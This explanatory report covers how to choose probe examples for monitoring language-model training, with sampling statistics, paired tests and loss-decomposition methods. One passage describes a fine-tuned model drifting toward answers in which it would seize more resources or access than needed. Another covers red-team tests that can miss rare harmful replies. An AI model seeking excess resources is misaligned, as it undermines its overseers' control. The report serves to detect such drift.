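# Choosing probe examples to monitor model capabilities during training: when a random sample misses a change in behaviour

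## What is a probe set, and what is it meant to show?

A probe set is a fixed collection of inputs on which developers repeatedly measure a language model during training. Each input, called a probe example, may be a passage of text, an arithmetic problem or a request to fix a program, with or without a reference answer. Researchers also call these collections validation sets, diagnostic sets or development suites, depending on what they contain. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and developers want to know along the way what the model has learned, what it has lost and whether the run has gone wrong. They cannot test everything people will later ask of the model, so they measure it on a limited number of inputs and infer the rest. Their choice of inputs therefore determines which changes they can see.

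### Steps, checkpoints and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which number in the millions in small research models and in the billions or more in commercial ones. In training, a program feeds the model a batch of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the tokens that followed, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Each adjustment is called a step. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the larger version of the open model Olmo 3 was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens at about 8 million per step, which makes well over half a million steps. At intervals the developers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and anyone who has it can test the model as it was at that point in training.

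The usual measure of error is the loss. If the model gave the correct next token a probability q, its loss on that token is −ln q: about 0.01 for a probability of 0.99, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. The loss on a single token or example is the per-example loss. The average over a whole set is the aggregate loss:

L(t) = (1/n) · (ℓ₁(t) + ℓ₂(t) + … + ℓₙ(t))

Here ℓᵢ(t) is the loss on example i at checkpoint t, and n is the number of examples. When an example has a reference answer, the Olmo 3 developers divide the loss on that answer by its length in bytes, so that long and short answers are comparable. Such a measure can change before the number of correct answers does. For example, a small model may fail every mathematics question in a test while the probability it gives to the right answers is already rising.

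### Following a run

To use a probe set, researchers fix the examples, measure the model on them at each checkpoint, and compare the curves. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, with a model of 1.5 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens. They set aside a validation set from the same mixture as the training text and recorded the loss on every one of its tokens at successive checkpoints, which gave them a curve for each token in addition to the average. They allowed the fitted curves to rise as well as fall, because a model can get worse at something it once predicted well.

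A probe set can also be as small as six examples. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) uses the same six to study when two small models learn to call an external tool, testing one model at 15 checkpoints and the other at 23. Five of the examples require a tool call, and the sixth has instructions that forbid one. The smaller model produced well-formed calls on all five at every checkpoint, but it gave nearly the same probability to starting a call on the sixth (the ratio of the two probabilities stayed between 0.98 and 1.28). It had learned to make calls but not when to withhold them, and only the sixth example provided evidence of that failure. The model was already making calls at the first saved checkpoint, so no choice of examples could have shown when this behaviour arose.

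Developers use the same probe examples throughout training so that scores from different checkpoints can be compared. If they drew new examples each time, a difference between two scores would mix a change in the model with a difference in how hard the examples were. However, anything missing from a fixed set is missing at every checkpoint, and measuring more often doesn't fix this.

### Other things called probes

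In the research literature, "probe" more often means an activation probe, a method described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). A researcher runs a trained model on some text, records its activations (the internal numbers it computes while producing its output), and trains a separate, usually small, classifier to predict some property from them, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information. A classifier with enough capacity may also have simply memorised its training examples.

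Activation probes are also used to monitor training, so they are easily confused with probe sets. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) proposes using them to quickly estimate how a checkpoint would do on a benchmark, a standard published test. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), researchers used both kinds of probe together. At each checkpoint, they trained a new classifier on the model's activations for diagnostic sets of 200 examples, to see whether the right answer could be read from the activations before the model could produce it.

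An activation probe can go out of date as the model changes during training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) fitted a probe to the starting model and kept it fixed while the model trained on a coding reward. The probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, whereas the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Roughly half of the apparent decline therefore came from the fixed probe no longer matching the model. A probe example has no fitted parameters, so it can't go out of date in this way, although it can become useless once the model always gets it right.

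*Let's Develop Data Probes to Fundamentally Understand How Data Affects LLM Performance*, a position paper by Wang, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), gives the term a third meaning. Its "data probes" are synthetic sequences drawn from a fully known random process. The paper requires a process that can be completely specified and sampled from, controls with a clear meaning, measurements that can be computed, and a statement in advance of what would refute each claim. Its example is a Markov chain with 128 symbols, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, with an average of one bit of unpredictability per symbol. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on the chain's output, let the model generate sequences, and computed how likely each sequence was under the original chain. When the model always chose the most probable symbol, it fell into a repeating loop that was too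 predictable for the chain (0.694 bits per symbol). At a high randomness setting, its sequences were too improbable (1.406 bits per symbol). Nobody can make this calculation for ordinary text, because its true distribution is unknown. The paper discusses the objection that sequences without meaning or facts may tell us little about models of real language, and its own comparison with a model trained on real text is only qualitative. Data probes also serve mainly as training material, unlike the probe examples discussed in this report, which developers normally keep out of the training data.

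### Three populations to sample from

A developer who wants a representative sample has to decide what it should represent. The most readily available population is the training data. By share of tokens, the main Olmo 3 training mixture is 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs and 6.9% code, with small amounts of mathematics and 0.04% encyclopedia text. By share of documents, PDFs fall to about 2% and code rises to nearly 14%. A random sample of documents can therefore differ considerably from a random sample of tokens, even apart from chance variation.

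User traffic looks quite different. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal matters made up 55 to 64% of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as work. The share of conversations in which people mainly express themselves grew over three years from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more. The participants were paid online workers, so these are not national figures. OpenAI's own *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding product Codex, and OpenAI notes that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use.

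Traffic also changes over time and differs between regions, so a sample of last year's requests from one country may not represent requests from other years or countries. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared groups of prompts using MAUVE, a similarity score where 1 means indistinguishable. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, and prompts from different regions averaged 0.05.

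The third population is a list of tests. Olmo 3's developers tracked their model on 43 tasks in six clusters, and two of those clusters concern code. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) finds that public benchmarks in general also favour code, mathematics and factual recall, and neglect everyday work such as adjusting the tone of a text. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) finds a similar gap in climate questions, where benchmarks centre on science and fact lookup while users want broader, more practical knowledge.

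The way a request is written can affect a model's success rate even when the underlying task is the same. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) tested this for programming in *RealSWE*. They found that 88% of the real requests they examined gave little more than a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. When they rewrote 381 benchmark problems to resemble real requests, without changing the required repair, the success rates of seven models fell by 6.4 percentage points on average.

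A random sample roughly reproduces the proportions of its source, which are no guide to those of any other population. Translation between Urdu and English is a distinct use of ChatGPT among the Pakistani participants, but the filters for Olmo 3's web data kept only English documents. A random sample of that data could represent the training text perfectly and still contain almost nothing that would reveal a change in Urdu translation. Test lists have a further weakness because developers use them to make decisions. For that reason, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the preceding model, urged other developers to declare which tests they monitor and to keep some unseen.

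### Skills, behaviour changes and capabilities

A skill is an ability common to a group of examples, so a model that learns it improves on all of them. A behaviour change is a difference between two checkpoints in what the model does on some group of inputs. It may be a gain, a loss, or something harder to grade, such as a new tendency to refuse requests. The affected share, p, is the fraction of the sampled population on which the change shows. It depends on both the change and the population. For the same improvement in Urdu translation, p may be substantial in one country's traffic but close to zero in an English corpus. Coverage is the extent to which a probe set contains examples of the skills and behaviours that could change.

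These definitions avoid the word "capability" because researchers don't agree on what it means. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes three possible meanings. A capability could be a match between the model and a desired function, such as addition, over a stated domain of inputs. It could be a mechanism inside the network that computes the function, whether or not the model ever uses it. Or it could be a statistical factor that explains why some models do better than others across many tests.

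Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, take five theories of ability from human testing. They argue that most AI evaluations tacitly adopt the simplest, in which ability is the average score and every question counts the same. Another treats ability as a list of separate skills, so that solving 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) sorts capabilities into 14 domains and 91 subskills. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items.

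Anwar and colleagues point out that a benchmark result depends heavily on which parts of the range of possible inputs the benchmark covers, and how densely. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether models can reason about other people's beliefs because they tested different samples. OpenAI's GPT-4 did markedly worse at counting when the correct answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100, so a test made of round numbers would have overstated its ability to count. An average score is also a poor guide to how a model will do on any particular input. The same problems apply to a probe set, which is a benchmark that someone runs many times.

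### Two probe sets for one change

Suppose a model is learning to add three-digit numbers. At an early checkpoint it adds each column correctly but drops every carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when a column reaches ten or more. By a later checkpoint it has learned to carry. (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, followed a real model on sums of this kind.)

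| Sum | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 234 + 152 | 386 | 386 |
| 410 + 265 | 675 | 675 |
| 278 + 154 | 322 (wrong) | 432 |
| 365 + 417 | 772 (wrong) | 782 |

A developer who uses these four sums as a probe set sees the score rise from two out of four to four out of four. A second developer, who uses only sums without carries, like the first two, sees a perfect score at both checkpoints and would naturally conclude that the model could already add and hasn't changed since. Testing ten thousand more sums without carries would only make the second developer more confident in that conclusion.

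A set with no carries is unlikely to come from a random draw of three-digit numbers, since about 87% of those sums involve a carry. It could easily come from a beginners' worksheet, and then even a random sample of the worksheet would contain no sums with a carry. A third developer has a hundred sums, one of which needs a carry. The score rises from 99 to 100, which looks like noise, but the record for that one sum shows that the answer changed from wrong to right.

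## How often will a random sample miss a change?

One of the third developer's hundred sums happened to need a carry. Developers who draw probe examples at random can use the affected share p and the number of examples n to calculate how often a sample will include an affected example. They can also calculate how many examples they need for the change to be visible in an average score, which is usually far more than they need to include one affected example.

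### The chance of drawing no affected example

A single random example falls outside the affected group with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the probability that all n examples fall outside it is

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

For small p, the probability that a sample contains no affected examples is close to e^(−pn), where pn is the average number of affected examples in a sample of size n. When pn is 1, a developer will therefore get no affected examples about 37% of the time.

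| Affected share p | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 3,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula. If a change affects one request in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 is as likely to miss it when drawn from a million requests as when drawn from a trillion. More training data therefore wouldn't make a miss more likely, provided that p stayed the same.

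The sample size n that includes at least one affected example 95% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A change with p = 0.001 needs about 3,000 examples, and one with p = 0.00001 needs about 300,000.

Doctors use the rule in reverse. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. If n patients have had no complications, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is 3/n. After 300 operations without a cut bile duct, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

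Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests. AdvBench is a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. If a model responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand, a random set of that size will show no harm 59% of the time. A clean result also does little to distinguish this model from one with half the harm rate, because it is 0.77 times as likely with the worse model as with the better one, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence. At a harm rate of 1%, however, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5%. Kaur concludes that such tests are not worthless, because they can provide good evidence about common failures and anyone can work out in advance which failures are too rare for them to detect reliably.

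The value of p also depends on how one measures the model. Kaur points out that a stricter grader, who flags borderline answers, raises the harm rate and so makes a given number of prompts more informative. Similarly, a change in training may affect the per-example loss on many inputs but the final answer on only a few.

The rule of three covers one change at a time, but developers usually want a set that would reveal any of a large number of changes. Suppose there are 1,000 skills and each appears in one example in a thousand. A random sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of missing any particular skill, so it will miss about 50 of them. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for categories in general, including gene mutations and animal species. A simple correction replaces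 3/n with ln(M/α)/n, where M is the number of categories and α is the accepted risk of error. For 1,000 skills and a 5% risk, the developer needs about 9,900 examples to be confident that the sample includes every skill with a share of at least 0.001. Colombi and colleagues warn that correcting only for the categories missing from the sample makes the bound fail more often than it should. They also prove that without a known limit on the number of categories, the sample size alone gives no useful bound, and the counts in the sample are needed as well. This is closer to the situation of a developer facing the long tail of skills in web text, who also has no agreed way to recognise a skill when it appears.

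### From one affected example to a visible change in the average

A sample that contains an affected example may still fail to reveal the change, because most developers look at an average. Take the difference in loss between two checkpoints on each example. Suppose the affected examples shift by d on average and the others by nothing. The average over the whole sample then shifts by

p · d + (1 − p) · 0 = p · d

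The individual differences also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of s. The average of n independent differences has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of s/√n.

A conventional test reports a change when the average lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time if nothing has changed. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, a real shift has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.8 in all. Setting p · d equal to 2.8 · s/√n and solving for n gives

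n = 7.84 · s² / (p · d)²

This is a special case of the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). In Miller's example, a test needs about 969 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points between two models. The formula divides by the square of the average difference, which is p · d for a change that affects only a few examples, so the required number grows with the square of 1/p. If a change becomes ten times rarer, a developer needs ten times as many examples to include it but a hundred times as many to detect it in the average.

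As an illustration with invented but reasonable figures, let p = 0.001, d = 2 nats and s = 0.3 nats. Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms, as in −ln q. A fall of 2 nats is a large improvement, because the model gives the correct token e², or about 7.4, times its former probability, for example 0.74 instead of 0.10. But in a random sample it moves the average by only 0.002 nats, and the developer needs about 176,000 examples to detect it 80% of the time.

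| Affected share p | Examples for a 95% chance of including one | Examples for an 80% chance of detecting the shift in the average | Affected examples among the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 1,800 | 18 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 176,000 | 176 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 17.6 million | 1,760 |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 1.76 billion | 17,600 |

With 3,000 examples, the developer in the illustration will probably have about three that are affected. But a shift of 0.002 nats is well below the standard error of 0.0055, so the test indicates a change only about 6.5% of the time, compared with 5% if the model had not changed.

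If the developer instead draws a hundred examples from the affected group, their average moves by the full 2 nats with a standard error of 0.03, so the shift is 67 standard errors from zero. The developer doesn't need to identify the group exactly. If only ten of the hundred are affected, the average moves by 0.2 nats and the standard error rises to about 0.067 because the sample is mixed, but the shift is still about three standard errors.

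Looking at individual examples can also reveal a change that the developer missed by averaging. Each affected example in the random sample of 3,000 shifts by 2 nats, nearly seven times the standard deviation. If the other differences followed a bell curve, the largest of them would be around 1.1 nats, so the affected examples would top a list of the biggest changes. Real differences probably include more extreme values, so some examples on that list would be there by chance.

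Kaplan saw this kind of dilution in a real model (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026). He fine-tuned a small open model on subtly harmful medical advice and tested it with 47 questions, each in several wordings, across seven kinds of behaviour. The overall share of acceptable answers fell by 2.6 percentage points, well within the noise. But the share fell by about 18 points on questions about whether the model would seize more resources or access than it needed.

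In all these formulas, n counts independent draws, but many examples are not independent. Miller discusses DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error was about three times what the simple formula gives, so the test is about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. The same problem affects a validation set of a million tokens from a thousand documents. If a skill appears in only a few documents, the number of documents is a better guide than the number of tokens to the risk of missing it.

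### Why developers should compare the same examples

In the illustration, 0.3 nats is the standard deviation of the difference between each example's losses at the two checkpoints. The losses themselves vary much more, because some passages are far easier to predict than others. Suppose their standard deviation is 1 nat at both checkpoints. If a developer draws a separate random sample of n examples for each checkpoint, the difference between the two average losses has a variance of 2/n, compared with 0.09/n if the same examples are used at both. Separate samples would need 22 times as many examples at each checkpoint, or about 3.9 million instead of 176,000.

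Miller gives the general reason. For two models A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to do worse on the same questions, and measuring both on the same questions lets the developer subtract it.

When both models' scores have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, pairing reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ) compared with separate samples. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a median reduction of 2.15 times across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. The factor of 22 above assumes a correlation of 0.955. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are far more alike than two models from a leaderboard, so a larger reduction is plausible, but developers would have to measure it on their own run.

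The usual paired method for answers that are either right or wrong is McNemar's test, from 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) adapts it to check whether a model has deteriorated after engineers optimised it. The developer counts the examples that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right. If the model's underlying accuracy hasn't changed, both directions are equally likely, and six changes would all go in the same direction about 3% of the time.

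By this standard the third developer, with one corrected sum in a hundred, has no evidence of a change, even though the two checkpoints gave different answers to that sum. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of noise, which helps explain why. Prediction noise arises because a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and data noise arises because the developer happened to pick these questions and not others. If each checkpoint always gives the same answer to the same sum, there is no prediction noise, and the answer has certainly changed. The developer still doesn't know whether the answers to other sums have changed too. The sensible next step is to write twenty more sums with carries and test both checkpoints on them.

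Prediction noise can greatly increase the number of examples a developer needs. Suppose that a share p of answers changes from wrong to right, and a further share f flips in either direction by chance. The variance of the differences is then close to p + f, and the required sample size is about 7.84 · (p + f)/p². For p = 0.001, the developer needs 7,840 examples if no answers flip by chance, and about 400,000 if 5% do. Kaplan cites work that found similar rates, in which versions of two OpenAI models gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when researchers asked again.

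Developers can reduce this noise by asking each question several times, or remove it by recording the probability of the correct answer instead of a generated answer. Miller calculates that on a test of 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one could lower the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Wang uses a test of 500 programming problems to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. With one answer per problem and a paired comparison, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, which is inconclusive. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors. However, repeating questions doesn't lower the miss probability.

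### Fixed and fresh samples

Using the same probe set at every checkpoint allows paired comparisons, but every measurement then depends on a single random draw. If a change affects a fraction p = 0.001 of examples, a fixed random sample of 1,000 misses it with probability 0.37, however many checkpoints there are.

A fixed set can also make a result look more certain than it is. Wang notes that a training curve measured on the same questions throughout shows only prediction noise. Two curves may stay clearly apart for the whole run even though their order would have been reversed on another 500 questions of the same kind. He considers the curve a reasonable guide when prediction noise is much larger than data noise. This was usually true in his measurements, but they covered only tests with correct and incorrect answers.

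With a new sample of 1,000 at each of ten checkpoints, the developer sees 10,000 different examples, and the chance of never drawing an affected one drops to 0.00005. But the developer loses the pairing, since the new examples have no earlier measurements to compare with.

A developer who has kept the earlier checkpoints can have both by drawing a new sample and running it on the current checkpoint and an earlier one, which takes about twice the computation. If the earlier checkpoint is always the previous one, an abrupt change between checkpoints six and seven can show up only in the sample for that pair, and the chance of missing it is again 0.37. If every new sample also runs on an old checkpoint, such as the first, each later sample gives another chance to find the change, but it won't show when the change happened. The developer could find that out by running the newly found examples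 on the checkpoints in between. Another option is to keep a fixed core of examples for smooth curves and draw the rest anew each time.

### Watching many groups at once

Splitting the probe set into groups reduces dilution, because a change can affect nearly every example in the right group. But each additional group is another chance for a false alarm. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, gives the standard calculation. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false positive in 20 independent tests at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Training runs involve many more comparisons. The Olmo 3 developers tracked 43 tasks. Testing each task for a change at 100 checkpoints, also at the 5% level, would have produced about 215 false alarms on average if the model never changed.

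Bonferroni's correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported changes. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) compares them in a simulation with 20 monitored quantities, five of which had shifted. Without correction, the monitor caught 99.8% of the real shifts, but 26% of its reports were false. Bonferroni's correction almost eliminated false reports but caught only 61% of the shifts. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure caught 91%, with just under 5% of reports false, and is probably the best trade-off for a developer who can easily recheck each alarm.

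With Bonferroni's correction for 1,000 groups, a result has to reach about 4.06 standard errors instead of 1.96. By the power formula above, each group needs about three times as many examples for the same 80% chance of detection. In the illustration, the developer who looked only at the overall average needed almost 60 times as many examples as it took to include a single affected one. If a group contains mostly affected examples, the threefold increase is small compared with the extra examples needed to detect the change in the overall average.

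A correction for multiple comparisons should count every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the report. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were no longer statistically significant. Chandrahas had only total scores, so he couldn't use paired tests, which might have confirmed some of those gaps.

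Repeated tests over time need a similar correction, but treating them as independent can be too strict because results at neighbouring checkpoints are closely related. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) proposes setting the threshold for a whole monitoring period, so that the chance of any false alarm in that period stays at the chosen level. In simulated periods of 7 and 14 days, this method detected real changes about as often as uncorrected daily tests in many settings.

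Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars, which assume that averages follow a bell curve, are inadequate for sets with fewer than a few hundred examples. Most groups within a probe set will be smaller than that. For right-or-wrong answers, the exact version of McNemar's test avoids this problem because it uses the counts directly.

A developer who finds a striking change in one group should confirm it with new examples. After his preliminary run, Kaplan wrote new questions for the two kinds of behaviour that had changed most. The drop was 18 points in the preliminary run and 12 points on the new questions, with a 95% interval from 8 to 17. The effect was real, but the first estimate was probably too high, because the largest of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate.

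### Where a random sample works well

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average over its population. The estimate from any one sample may be too high or too low, but the errors average to zero across all the samples the developer might have drawn. This holds for any kind of change, so the developer doesn't need a theory of what the model will learn or forget. A small sample will also usually include examples of a common change. If a change affects 5% of inputs, 60 random examples have a 95% chance of including at least one affected input.

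A random sample also lets a developer put an upper limit on how common a missed change could be. If 3,000 random examples show no change, and a change would be recognisable on each affected example, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in a thousand has changed. Hand-picked examples don't support that conclusion, however carefully chosen. The limit applies only to the population the sample was drawn from, and how common a change is may have little to do with how much it matters. One harmful answer in 10,000 could matter more than a change of tone in half of all replies.

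Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, recommend that teams measuring rare failures in a deployed system search its records for signals that go with those failures, such as retries or unusually long records. They would still keep some random records in every batch, because an automatic classifier tends to find the kinds of failure it already recognises, and user complaints lead only to problems that users notice and report.

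## Why can the average stay smooth while single skills change abruptly?

A change that affects few examples barely moves the aggregate loss, as the power calculation showed. But even a change that affects many examples can be invisible in the loss curve if the model is learning other things just before and just after it.

### Adding up S-shaped curves

Suppose a model learns five skills, A to E, and each skill matters for a fifth of the probe examples. The loss on each group starts at 1 nat and falls to 0 along an S-shaped curve:

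ℓₖ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^((t − τₖ)/250))

Here t is the training step and τₖ is the step at which the loss on skill k has fallen halfway. The halfway points are 1,000 for A, 2,000 for B, and so on up to 5,000 for E. The loss on each skill takes about 1,100 steps to fall from 90% of its initial value to 10%.

| Loss in nats | Step 500 | Step 1,500 | Step 2,500 | Step 3,500 | Step 4,500 | Step 5,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
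| Skill A | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Skill B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Skill C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Skill D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Skill E | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

From each column to the next, the loss on one skill drops by about 0.76 nats while the average drops by about 0.2. Between steps 1,500 and 4,500, the average stays within about 0.005 nats of a straight line. A developer who saw only the bottom row couldn't tell that the model had learned five separate things, or when. If each skill took 100 steps to learn instead of 1,100, the average would look like a staircase. But with 1,000 skills instead of five, each stair would be only 0.001 nats high, and ordinary noise would hide it.

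Real loss curves fall steeply at first and then ever more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of steps. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) derives such a curve from skills that a model learns one after another, the most common first. Suppose the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to k^−(α+1). Once the model has learned the first k skills, the remaining loss comes from the rarer ones, whose combined frequency is roughly proportional to k^−α. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss falls with training time t as t^(−α/(α+1)). For α = 1, the hundredth skill is 10,000 times rarer than the first and takes 10,000 times as long to learn. About a hundredth of the loss is left by then.

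Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a similar result for two-layer networks. Their network learns a sum of many functions, with the p-th weighted by p^−β. It makes almost no progress on each function until shortly before a particular time, then learns it rapidly. For the p-th function, that time grows as p^β. The total squared error falls as t^((1−2β)/β) until the network runs out of units, so with β = 1 it falls as 1/t. The proof assumes random inputs and functions that don't overlap, but language skills presumably do overlap.

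Wang and colleagues tested the idea on real text. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each validation token:

ℓᵢ(t) ≈ final loss + Δᵢ · [1 − σ(λᵢ(t − τᵢ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Δᵢ is the size of the drop, λᵢ its sharpness, and τᵢ the token's learning time. In each of seven categories of text, the median drop was within 5% of the overall median, and the average shape of the drop was almost identical. But the timing differed. The model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages early, mathematics later, and code last. It learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens predictable from a few preceding words before tokens that needed a long context. Wang and colleagues replaced every token's drop with a single common shape, keeping only the learning times, and could still reconstruct the slope of the aggregate loss. In a model with 19 million weights, the reconstruction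 accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variance in that slope, depending on the training data and the method of splitting text into tokens.

They also trained a small model on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common. The model learned the short expressions first and the long ones last, and its average loss fell almost in a straight line, as in the table above. This supports the view that the shape of the average comes from when the model learns each skill. It is weaker evidence that the model learns each skill abruptly, because a fitted S-curve always has a centre, even if the token's loss fell gradually. Wang and colleagues present the curve as a simple way to extract the main drop from noisy data, and don't claim that the loss follows it exactly.

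### Examples that need several skills

Looking at each example's own loss curve can reveal abrupt changes that the average hides. This works well if each example depends on one skill, but many depend on several.

The tens digit of 278 + 154 is 3, because 7 + 5 gives 12 and the carry from the units column raises the 2 to a 3. A model that can't add spreads its probability evenly over all ten digits, so its loss on this token is ln 10, or 2.30. If it then learns to add columns but not to detect carries, it splits its probability evenly between 2 and 3, and the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69. When it learns to detect carries, the loss falls to nearly zero. The loss curve for this token therefore has two drops, which may be far apart in training.

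The tens digit of 234 + 152 has no incoming carry, but its loss curve would be the same, because the model would split its probability between 8 and 9 until it learned to detect whether a carry was coming. Grouping tokens by their loss curves would therefore put the two digits together, even though only one requires a carry. The order of learning also matters. If the model learned to detect carries before it could add columns, the loss on these tokens would not change at that point, because its probability would still be spread across ten digits.

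Wang and colleagues make a similar simplification in their theory. They assume that a model learns to predict a token at about the time it learns the last regularity needed for the prediction. The token's main drop therefore shows only when the model learned that last regularity. Michaud and colleagues had earlier called tokens that combine several skills polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. Kangaslahti and colleagues adopt the term, and their method tries to separate the skills within a single example.

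### Splitting the loss by direction

The method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), treats a model's weights as a point in space. If a model has nine million weights, the space has nine million dimensions, and each training step moves the point a little. A direction in this space is a particular combination of weight changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues assume that learning a skill moves the weights along a characteristic direction. If so, for every example that needs the skill, the part of the loss change due to movement in that direction should show the skill being learned.

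The researchers first choose the directions. At regular intervals in training, they compute the Hessian of the loss, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. They then add the direction of strongest curvature at right angles to those already chosen. They expect such directions to correspond to distinctions the model is learning to make. Some directions only reflect the weights swinging back and forth, so the researchers drop any direction along which the average loss rises over the whole run.

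They then split the change in each example's loss between two neighbouring checkpoints:

L(x; θₜ₊₁) − L(x; θₜ) ≈ Σ_b [ g_b · m_b + ½ · c_b · m_b² ]

In this formula:

- x is the example, and θₜ stands for the weights at checkpoint t.
- b is one of the chosen directions, and the sum runs over all of them.
- g_b is the slope of the example's loss along b at checkpoint t.
- m_b is the distance the weights moved along b.
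- c_b is the curvature of the example's loss along b.

Calculating c_b separately for each example would take too much compute, so the researchers estimate it from the curvature for the whole data set, scaled by how much the example's slope changed relative to the overall slope. The curvature term made little difference in practice.

Splitting the change in an example's loss by direction can reveal larger changes that partly cancel out. Suppose the weights move 0.1 along one direction, where the loss has a slope of −3, and 0.2 along another, where the slope is +1. Ignoring curvature, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 nats and the second raises it by 0.2, so the loss falls by only 0.1 overall.

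Kangaslahti and colleagues add up an example's loss changes along one direction from the start of training and call the resulting curve the projected loss. They group examples with similar curves separately for each direction, so an example can belong to different groups along different directions. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, leaves outliers unassigned. Before clustering, they remove the examples whose projected loss rises over the run. They therefore tested POLCA as a way to find gained skills, and a developer worried about lost skills would have to change this step.

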